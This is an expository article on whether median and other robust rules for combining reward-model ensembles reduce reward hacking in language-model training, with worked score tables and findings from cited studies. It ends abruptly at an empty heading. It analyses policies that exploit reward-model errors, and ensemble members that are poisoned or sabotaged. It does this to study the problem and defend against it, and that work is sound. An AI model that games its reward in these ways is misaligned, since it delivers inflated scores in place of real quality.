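# Robust aggregation of reward-model ensembles: does outvoting bad members reduce reward hacking?

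## Reward models, ensembles and the ways a member can be wrong

Robust aggregation of reward-model ensembles is a proposed defence against reward hacking in language models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score, which estimates how good the response is. Developers train language models to produce high-scoring responses, or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Because the estimates have errors, searching for high scores also finds responses whose scores are too high. In reward hacking, which many papers call overoptimisation, the optimised reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

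An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that all score the same response. An aggregation rule combines their scores into a single reward. The simplest rule is to take the average, but a large enough error in one member can shift the average by any amount. Robust aggregation instead uses a rule such as the median, which limits how far any one member's score can move the result. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces reward hacking. If most members are right about most responses, a robust rule outvotes the few that are wrong. But optimisation may find responses that most members overrate, and the median then discards the lone low score that would have exposed the problem. Some researchers would instead keep that score and lower the reward whenever members disagree.

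### From preference pairs to an optimised policy

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, human or machine, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these marks to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

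Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training procedure from this formula. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into one number, and adjusts the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). It approaches zero when the chosen response scores much higher, and it grows with the gap when the rejected response scores higher. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, it does not constrain their level. This causes considerable problems for an ensemble, though not for a single reward model.

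The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n. The language model, called the policy in the literature, samples n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. The amount of optimisation grows with n, and researchers measure it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so it rises very slowly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reached a KL divergence of about 8.4.

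Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy π₀ and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state the well-known solution: the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential shows what an error in the score costs. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by one point. With β = 1 the response becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits how far the policy can go with an error, but the error itself stays in the score.

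### Measuring reward hacking without human labels

Detecting a fall in true quality requires a way to measure it, and collecting enough human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a method that most later experiments have copied. They treated the scores of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as true quality. They used this reference evaluator (which they called a "gold" reward model) to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Then they optimised a policy against a small model and scored its outputs with the large one along the way.

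The reference score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the reference score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The constants a and b varied smoothly with the size of the small model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000.

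Gao and colleagues used the same design to test the KL penalty. They found that the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with a 7-billion-parameter reference evaluator and deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. With a single reward model, overoptimisation disappeared only once the penalty weight reached 0.2, and at that weight the policy improved much less than it could have. A better reward signal is attractive because it might avoid this loss.

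Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied the design at a larger scale to study how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. In their theory, the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons add only a fixed amount to the budget. A policy optimised beyond that budget risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

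The weak point of the design is the reference evaluator, which is itself a model with errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used two. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. The other was PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better of two responses. PaLM-2-Large revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, probably because a model trained on the same data makes some of the same mistakes.

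Noise in the evaluator can make an ensemble's shared errors look larger than they are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider an evaluator whose score equals true quality plus its own random noise. An experimenter who computes each member's error by subtracting the evaluator's score subtracts the same noise from every member. The noise is then indistinguishable from an error that all members share, while the disagreement among them is unchanged. An evaluator too closely related to the members has the opposite effect and hides their shared errors.

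Tasks with checkable answers avoid both problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes a training run against a learned reward model for helpfulness in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern with an ensemble. Four language models from different developers judged solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average of the log-probabilities they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved for a while, then declined as the ensemble's reward kept rising. Because the experiment used an average, a median might still do better.

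### Putting the members on one scale

For a median to be meaningful, the members' scores must be comparable, and Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a member's scores for a prompt x leaves its fit to the preference data unchanged. This is harmless with one reward model, because the constant does not change which of n responses scores highest, and it cancels in the formula for the optimal policy.

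Each member of an ensemble has its own constant, and some aggregation rules depend on these constants. Suppose members 1 and 3 score response P at 1 and response Q at 0, while member 2 scores P at 0 and Q at 1. The median is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so P wins, as it would by majority vote. If member 1's constant rises by 5 and member 3's falls by 5, P's scores become 6, 0 and −4, with a median of 0, and Q's become 5, 1 and −5, with a median of 1. Q now wins, although no member has changed its preference, because member 2 has the middle score for both responses and so decides the result alone. The minimum also depends on the constants, since a member whose constant is far enough below the others always decides the result. Of these three rules, only the mean is unaffected, because the constants add the same amount to the total for every response to the prompt.

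Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minima are meaningless until something fixes C(x), and they fix it during training. To the Bradley-Terry objective J(r), the average log-probability of the annotators' choices, they attach a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair:

J_reg(r) = J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²], with η = 0.01.

(The sign before η should be a minus, not the plus printed in the paper, because J is maximised and only a minus sign pulls the sums towards zero.) A pair scored 7 and 5 has the same difference as a pair scored 1 and −1, but the second pair gives a higher J because its scores sum to zero. For every member, a score of zero then marks the midpoint of a typical training pair for that prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", have no free constant and don't need this term.

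A common alternative is to normalise scores after training. Afrin and Shihab take a separate calibration set, compute each member's average score μ and a measure τ of its scale, and replace every score s by (s − μ)/τ. This puts members with wide and narrow ranges on the same scale. Because μ and τ are computed across all prompts, however, the method doesn't remove prompt-specific constants. A member may average zero overall and still score every answer to a medical question one point too high. Such offsets also inflate the measured disagreement, so a rule that penalises disagreement would respond to differences between members that have nothing to do with the response.

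### Corrupted members and over-optimised members

A member's score can be wrong even when the scales are aligned, and the timing of the error matters a great deal. A corrupted member was wrong before optimisation began, because someone poisoned its training data or tampered with its weights, or because its labels were bad. The fault stays with that member on every response, so if one of five members is corrupted, the fraction stays at one in five for the whole training run. An engineer can choose an aggregation rule to suit that fraction.

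An over-optimised member is accurate on ordinary text but wrong on the outputs that optimisation has found, so testing it on held-out preference data can't expose the problem in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data. On a summarisation task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used one model to choose among sampled summaries and scored its choices with the others. For a single random summary, the average score was 0.67 from all the models. For the best of 64, the average was 2.88 from the model used to choose and 2.35 from models with other pretraining runs. The search caused this gap, and choosing with a different model would have produced it on different summaries.

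With over-optimisation, whether a member is wrong depends on the response. Member 5 may overrate one response and members 1, 2 and 3 another, so an aggregation rule can't rely on a fixed number of bad members. Optimisation also selects for combinations of errors that raise the aggregate. One very large error is enough to raise a mean, whereas raising the median of five takes moderate errors from three members.

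Experiments do not always separate the two cases. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the wrong labels were in place before optimisation, as they would be under corruption. But all five members learned from the same data, errors included, and differed only in their random seeds. The bad labels therefore affected the whole ensemble equally, leaving no faulty minority for a robust rule to outvote.

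### Five rules applied to one set of scores

Write r₁ to r₅ for the five members' scores of one response, and r̄ for their average. The five rules are:

- the mean, r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)/5;
- the median, the third of the five scores in order of size;
- the trimmed mean, here the average of the middle three scores after dropping the highest and the lowest;
- the minimum, the lowest of the five scores;
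- the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, r̄ − 0.5 · (1/5) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)².

The median and the trimmed mean are robust rules, while the minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic ones that lower the reward when members disagree, on the assumption that disagreement is a sign of error. Coste and colleagues introduced both pessimistic rules to this problem, and the factor of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n runs.

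The table applies the rules to invented scores. Response A is a good answer. B, C and D are bad answers that are scored too high by one member, three members and all five members, respectively. A2 is the same answer as A, scored after someone has sabotaged the fifth member.

| Response | Scores of the five members | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
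| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | −0.5, −0.4, −0.6, −0.5, 8.0 | 1.20 | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.60 | −4.58 |
| C | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, −1.5, −1.6 | 0.46 | 1.70 | 0.67 | −1.60 | −0.89 |
| D | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| A2 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, −6.0 | −0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −6.00 | −4.34 |

Suppose first that best-of-n selects among A, B and C. Using the mean selects B. Four members score it at about −0.5, but the single 8.0 adds 1.6 points to the average and lifts it above A. Using the median removes this problem but selects C, which two members score far below A. Their low scores don't affect the result, because the median of C would be 1.7 whether they scored it at −1.5 or at 1.6.

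The other three rules pick A. The minimum and the variance penalty do so by a wide margin, and the variance penalty takes 5.8 points from B and 1.3 from C. (Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of half the variance, which leads to the same choice on these scores.) The trimmed mean picks A by a narrower margin. It drops one of C's two low scores, and the other is just enough to keep C below A. If both dissenting members had scored C at −0.4, its trimmed mean would have been 1.03 and C would have won. Two robust rules can therefore disagree on the same response, depending on how much the dissenting scores affect each rule's result.

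Once D is among the candidates, every rule ranks it first. D's scores are A's with one point added to each, and a truly better answer would show the same pattern. The members disagree about D exactly as much as they do about A, so a rule that penalises disagreement lowers both answers equally. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a test of the answer, could distinguish D from a real improvement.

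A2 shows how pessimistic rules can fail. The response is as good as A, and four members give it the same scores they gave A. The median and the trimmed mean still return 1.00, but the minimum returns −6.00, so one sabotaged member can veto any answer it is set to reject. The veto does not lead to a safe choice. When best-of-n chooses among A2, B and C, the minimum now picks B and the variance penalty picks C. The median also picks C, for the same reason as before. Of the five rules, only the trimmed mean still picks A2, the good answer.

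## The case for robust aggregation: a faulty minority can be outvoted

The idea of outvoting a bad member comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), considered measurements drawn from a contaminated distribution

F = (1 − ε)·G + ε·H,

where G is well behaved, ε is the share of contamination, and H can be any distribution at all. In an ensemble, G describes the honest members, meaning those that nobody has corrupted, and H describes the corrupted ones. Because H is arbitrary, the bad scores may be random, systematic or chosen by an attacker. Huber looked for the estimate of the centre that does best against the worst H, and found a family of estimators that lie between the mean and the median.

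Frank Hampel, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), studied how an estimate T reacts when a tiny fraction of the data moves to a single value x. The influence function is the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean this equals x minus the mean, which grows without limit. For the median it has the same size for every x above the centre, so a wild score shifts the result no more than a mildly high one. Huber's estimators behave like the mean near the centre and like the median further out. With a redescending estimator, such as Tukey's bisquare, a score that lies far enough out has no influence at all.

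The influence function describes very small contamination. For larger amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the concept to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. For an ensemble of five, this share can be stated as a number of members. The table shows this for response B from the previous section, the bad answer that four members scored between −0.6 and −0.4 and the fifth scored at 8.0. The middle columns show the effect of raising the fifth score to 800, and then the fourth as well.

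| Estimator | Response B | Fifth score at 800 | Fourth and fifth at 800 | Bad members needed for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 159.60 | 319.70 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (middle three) | −0.47 | −0.47 | 266.37 | 2 |
| Median | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 3 |
| Huber | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.23 | 3 |
| Bisquare | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 |

With two bad members, the Huber estimate of −0.23 is still close to the three honest scores but higher than all of them. Bounded influence therefore doesn't guarantee that some honest member gave a score at least as high as the estimate. The median does guarantee this, as shown below.

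Robust rules are somewhat less precise than the mean when no member is faulty. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, their median is about as precise as a mean of 3.5 members, and their trimmed mean about as precise as a mean of 4.4. The Huber estimate with its usual tuning keeps about 95% of the mean's efficiency in large samples.

### Reweighting response B

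The Huber estimate is a weighted average in which scores far from the centre count for less. The calculation starts from the median m and a robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, rescaled to match the standard deviation of normal data:

s = 1.4826 · median |rᵢ − m|.

Each member then gets the weight

wᵢ = min(1, k·s / |rᵢ − m|), with k = 1.345.

For response B the median is −0.5, and the five absolute deviations are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 8.5. Their median is 0.1, so s is 0.148 and k·s is 0.2. Four members lie within 0.2 of the median and keep a weight of 1. The member that scored 8.0 gets a weight of 0.2/8.5, or about 0.02. The weighted average is then −0.45, and further rounds with the same s barely change it. A score of 800 would get a weight of 0.00025 and produce the same −0.45, because the weight is inversely proportional to the score's distance from the median.

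Deleting every score more than three standard deviations from the mean can never remove a score from a five-member ensemble. An extreme score shifts the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation, so no score in a sample of five can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean. The 8.0 in response B lies at that limit. A second bad score can make both harder to detect, and the statistician Po-Ling Loh warns in lecture slides that multiple outliers can "mask" one another. A rule based on the median and the median absolute deviation avoids these problems as long as the bad scores are a minority.

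### The range guarantee

If fewer than half the members are corrupted, the median always lies within the range of the honest scores. With n members, where n is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 scores are at or below the median, counting the median itself. If q members are corrupted and q is less than half of n, then (n + 1)/2 is greater than q, so at least one of those scores is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest score is at or above the median.

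The limits are tighter with one corrupted member in five. If the honest scores are h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃ ≤ h₄, the median is h₂ when the corrupted score is below h₂, h₃ when it is above h₃, and the corrupted score itself when it falls between them. The corrupted member can therefore move the reward only between h₂ and h₃. On response A2, the good answer that a sabotaged member scored at −6.0, this interval runs from 1.0 to 1.1.

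The trimmed mean also limits the influence of a faulty minority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a paper on distributed training in which some machines may send false updates, bounds the distance between the trimmed mean and the honest average in terms of the spread of the honest inputs. With one bad input in five, the bound is about 1.6 standard deviations of the honest inputs.

The proof for the median holds for any response, no matter how many samples were searched to find it, and even against an attacker who knows the rule. If best-of-n returns a response with a median reward of 3, at least two of the four honest members scored it 3 or higher. This guarantee is a considerable advantage over defences that work only while errors stay small, since optimisation tends to find large errors.

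The guarantee still leaves room for reward hacking. Where the honest members disagree, the corrupted member's score determines which of them sets the reward, and a policy may drift towards responses where the gap between h₂ and h₃ is wide. Differences in the members' scales widen this gap needlessly. More seriously, the honest members may be wrong. If three of them overrate a response, the median will overrate it too, while staying within the honest range. When members are over-optimised, the condition that fewer than half are wrong must hold for each response the search finds.

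### A measurement on robot actions

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested the range guarantee directly on simulated robots. The robots' control policy repeatedly predicts a short series of future movements. These series overlap, so in the main experiments seven or eight predictions usually cover each moment. The standard method executes their weighted mean. Jiang instead used the median of each movement coordinate, and attacked some of the camera images to corrupt a known number of predictions.

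At 53,704 of the attacked timesteps, fewer than half the predictions were corrupted. The median always stayed within the range of the clean predictions at these timesteps, while the mean fell outside it at 81% to 93% of them, depending on the task and the strength of the corruption. When exactly half the predictions were corrupted, the median fell outside the range 71% to 84% of the time, and when more than half were corrupted, it did so 87% to 96% of the time. In both cases the mean fell outside even more often, and usually by a larger distance.

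Staying in range also helped the robots finish their tasks, which is a more useful result than the zero, since the zero only confirms the proof. In the largest comparison, 200 attempts at moving a can into a bin, the success rate rose from 33.5% with the mean to 67.5% with the median. Across 25 combinations of set-up and corruption level, the median was never worse than the mean and was significantly better in 15. The median recovered 82% of the lost performance when the attack ran for 50 optimisation steps, and still recovered 78% when it ran for 500. A defence that instead retrained the vision system to be less sensitive recovered 44% of the loss under a published attack and only 7% under a stronger version.

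Jiang also let a hypothetical attacker choose the corrupted values to move the median as far as the guarantee allows. Success on the can task stayed above 95%, but fell to 88% in one setting when the attacker always pushed in the same direction. On a harder task, the same change lowered success from 83.5% to 65%. Reward optimisation resembles this consistent push because it always favours higher reward, so shifts in the median within the range of honest values could matter more in training than the 95% result suggests.

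The median offered no protection when the attack was a fixed pattern in the simulated scene, because the pattern distorted every prediction in nearly the same way. The success rate was then 19% with either rule. The median would also fail to protect against errors that all reward models share.

### How much search an independent error survives

The median can also help when no member is corrupted, provided that the members make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five members badly overrates a random response with probability p. The median overrates it only if at least three members do, which has probability

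10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 10p³ for small p.

With p = 0.01, this probability is about one in 100,000. Among 1,000 sampled responses, a single reward model overrates 10 on average, and the median overrates 0.01. Best-of-n is therefore almost certain to have an exploit to choose from when it uses a single model, compared with a chance of about 1% when it uses the median. Even at 12,500 samples, the most that Coste and colleagues drew, the median overrates only 0.12 responses on average.

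The mean can do worse than a single model here. If an error is large enough to dominate the average even after division by five, one mistaken member is enough to create an exploit. The probability of at least one mistake is 4.9%, so the expected number of exploits among 1,000 responses is 49.

These figures assume that p stays fixed, which is reasonable for best-of-n because the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning can raise p because it shifts the policy towards highly rewarded responses. The median fails on 0.9% of responses at p = 0.1 and 16% at p = 0.3, and at p = 0.5 it fails as often as a single model. Whether the members fail independently matters at least as much as p. If all five share a mistake on one response in a thousand, the expected number of exploits among 1,000 samples rises from 0.01 to about 1, and making their separate mistakes rarer would not bring it below 1.

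### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

How the median compares with the mean depends on how common very large errors are. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose each of five members has an independent, heavy-tailed error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The mean error then exceeds 10 with a probability of about 4 in 100,000, nearly always because one member's error exceeds 50. The median error exceeds 10 with a probability of about 1 in 100 million.

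With normal errors, which have light tails, the mean does better than the median instead. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, the mean's error exceeds 2 about 4 times in a million and the median's about 114 times. Afrin and Shihab show that with light-tailed errors, averaging limits how much search inflates the score. Apart from a constant for the prompt, the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates is at most √(2v·log K), where v bounds the variance of the averaged error. With K = 1,000 and unit-variance normal errors, the bound is 3.7 for one model and 1.7 for the mean of five independent ones.

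Heavy tails also undermine the usual safeguard of penalising the policy for its KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from reward error, true quality needn't improve at all.

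The proof uses a policy that gives a very small probability to responses with an enormous error. With the earlier 1/t³ tail, a policy that produces responses with an error above one million once in 100,000 times gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. The KL penalty therefore discourages this exploit when the tail is exponential but has almost no effect when it is 1/t³.

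A median removes this problem if only a minority of members have heavy-tailed errors. By the range guarantee, the reward can't exceed the highest honest score, and the honest scores have light tails. If all five members have heavy tails, the median's tail is thinner but still heavy. In the example, the median would exceed t with probability about 10/t⁹, and the same exploit would still need a KL divergence of only 0.001.

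Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify, and a stronger search might find larger errors.

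These results weaken the case for the median as a cure for ordinary reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had already seen true quality fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because responses with large scoring errors also tend to be worse. An ensemble member that scores a bad answer at 8.0 while the others score it near −0.5 may be fairly rare unless someone has tampered with that member.

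Other remedies change the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes moving probability into the extreme tail more heavily. It proves that, for a broad class of tails, the reward then can't grow without limit at a fixed divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward also prevents the failure but can introduce a different error. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

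### Proposals and uses in language-model training

Eisenstein and colleagues proposed the median for reward-model ensembles as "a robust estimate of the true reward". They expected different models to err in different ways, so the ensemble would correct a member that gave a bad output a high score. They also wrote that, intuitively, an aggregation rule should return a lower score when members disagree. The median does not always do this, and response C in the previous section is an example.

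*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the median for a different reason: human labellers may misreport their preferences to steer a model their way. Social choice theory shows that, under certain conditions, nobody gains by lying to a median rule. The method fits separate reward parameters to each labeller's data and takes the median of each parameter. Because the fitted parameters are uncertain, it then evaluates a policy pessimistically, using the worst median consistent with the data. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) aggregates quality scores robustly because some evaluators in an open network may be malicious. Both proposals address corruption by a minority, where the range guarantee is strongest.

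Several recent training methods use robust rules without applying them to an ensemble of reward models. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models, each given three versions of a prompt, to judge how much the better response in each preference pair differs from the worse one. It takes the median over the prompts and the mean over the models, and uses the result to set how strongly each pair influences training. On three of the student models, this method scored 0.06 to 0.63 percentage points below a tuned baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the median, and *SP2DPO* lists trimmed and Huber-type rules only as future options.

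In that method, a single bad model can move the mean of the three by at most 0.09, because each model's value must lie between 0.03 and 0.3. Bounding scores this way limits each model's influence even when the scores are simply averaged. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to a single reward model by passing the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) clips the score for each criterion in a grading rubric before adding them up. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* instead discourages abnormally large scores during reward-model training.

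Bounded scores would pick the good answer, A, in the invented examples from the previous section. If each member's score passes through σ before averaging, A gets 0.73, B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.58. A still wins after its fifth score is sabotaged, by 0.593 to 0.585. Unlike the median, the average also reflects the low scores that two members give C. However, A's margin after the sabotage is very thin, and the result depends on where zero lies on each member's scale.

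### What five members can support

Most of the theory of robust estimation concerns large samples, and five is a very small one. The Huber weights depend on the scale estimate s. Even the ordinary standard deviation of five normal values is typically off by about a third, and the median absolute deviation is noisier. For five members, it is the third-smallest distance from the median. The smallest distance is always zero, so the estimate depends heavily on the two other scores closest to the median. If the second member had scored response B at −0.5 instead of −0.4, three scores would have been identical and s would have been zero. Every member with a different score would then have received a weight of zero, including the non-faulty one at −0.6.

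An engineer would set a minimum value for s, or estimate the normal spread between members once from a large calibration set. A fixed scale is more stable, but it may be too narrow for unusual responses, where non-faulty members differ more.

Experiments on reinforcement learning show that the scale needs as much protection as the centre. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how far its score exceeds the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) tests making only the centre robust. When one of 16 rewards was perturbed, the ordinary method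 inflated the scale 27-fold and kept 3.6% of the contrast between the clean responses, while a robust centre alone kept 3.5%. The result improved only when the method also limited the perturbed reward's effect on the scale. These rules act across responses rather than ensemble members, but a Huber estimate with an ordinary standard deviation would be open to the same failure.

The trimmed mean needs no scale, but it requires choosing how many scores to drop. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), which uses a trimmed mean to filter tampered rewards outside language models, assumes the corrupted fraction is known. The median needs neither a scale nor a fraction, but most members must be uncorrupted, and an odd number of members is preferable. With four members, the median averages the two middle scores, so two corrupted members with extreme scores on the same side can move it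 without limit.

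## The case against: a robust score can hide the errors that optimisation finds

The range guarantee holds for a response only if fewer than half the members are wrong about it. The case against robust aggregation is that optimisation tends to find responses for which this condition fails. A fault may affect every member, or only three of five, in which case a robust rule discards the two correct scores. The three may also differ from one response to the next, so no particular member is the cause.

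### Errors that every member shares

Write member i's score for a response as

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ,

where q is the true quality, c is the shared error and uᵢ is the member-specific error. Adding a constant to all five scores doesn't change their order, so the median and the trimmed mean rise by exactly that constant. The Huber estimate rises by the same amount, because the distances between the scores stay the same, and with them the scale s and the weights. The shared error therefore reaches the reward in full:

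median(r₁, …, r₅) = q + c + median(u₁, …, u₅).

A robust rule can reduce only the last term. The members' disagreement doesn't register c either, since it depends only on differences between scores.

Ensembles in general have this weakness, though, not just those that use robust rules. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty also keep all of c in the score, which is why all five rules gave the top rank to response D, the bad answer that every member overrates.

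Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors when they trained policies against individual reward models and against the average of five, then looked for habits that the preference data did not explain. Training with the ensemble doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. It also doubled the length of the longest passage that a summary shared with the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and this happened with every member of the ensemble. The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad responses, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, where optimisation can move a policy.

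Language models that act as judges also share errors, and taking the median of their verdicts does not remove them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three such judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On 84 ratings that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate was only 50%, based on how often they gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. A jury that took the median verdict never beat the most accurate single judge by a statistically clear margin.

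That comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which judge will be the most accurate. Some of the errors may also be defensible readings. Several people rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those.

### What disagreement measures

How much error an ensemble removes depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab analyse this for the mean. Suppose J members have errors with equal variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error ē is then

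Var(ē) = σ² · [1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J].

If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is σ²/J, and each new member reduces it. If they have a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many members are added. The effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same variance, and it never exceeds 1/ρ.

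Let D be the disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the members have no separate offsets for the prompt, its expected value is

E[D] = σ² · (1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J.

The two expressions add up to σ², so as the correlation rises, the error remaining in the mean grows by exactly as much as the disagreement shrinks.

The table shows this for five members with σ = 1. The median column assumes normally distributed errors with shared and independent parts. The last column gives an upper limit, derived below, on how much the mean overstates the quality of the best of 1,000 responses.

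| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Error variance of the median | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The ensemble in the last row has the least disagreement and the largest error, so someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust it most. Its mean and median are almost equally inaccurate, so the choice between them matters little once the members share most of the error.

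Disagreement misses this error because it depends only on how the members' errors differ. With two members, the error in the mean depends on the sum of their errors, and the disagreement depends on the difference. For larger ensembles, Afrin and Shihab treat the errors as a vector and split it into two parts. One lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and shifts all the scores equally. The other is at right angles to that direction and moves the scores apart. Averaging keeps the first part and cancels the second, while disagreement depends only on the second.

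### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

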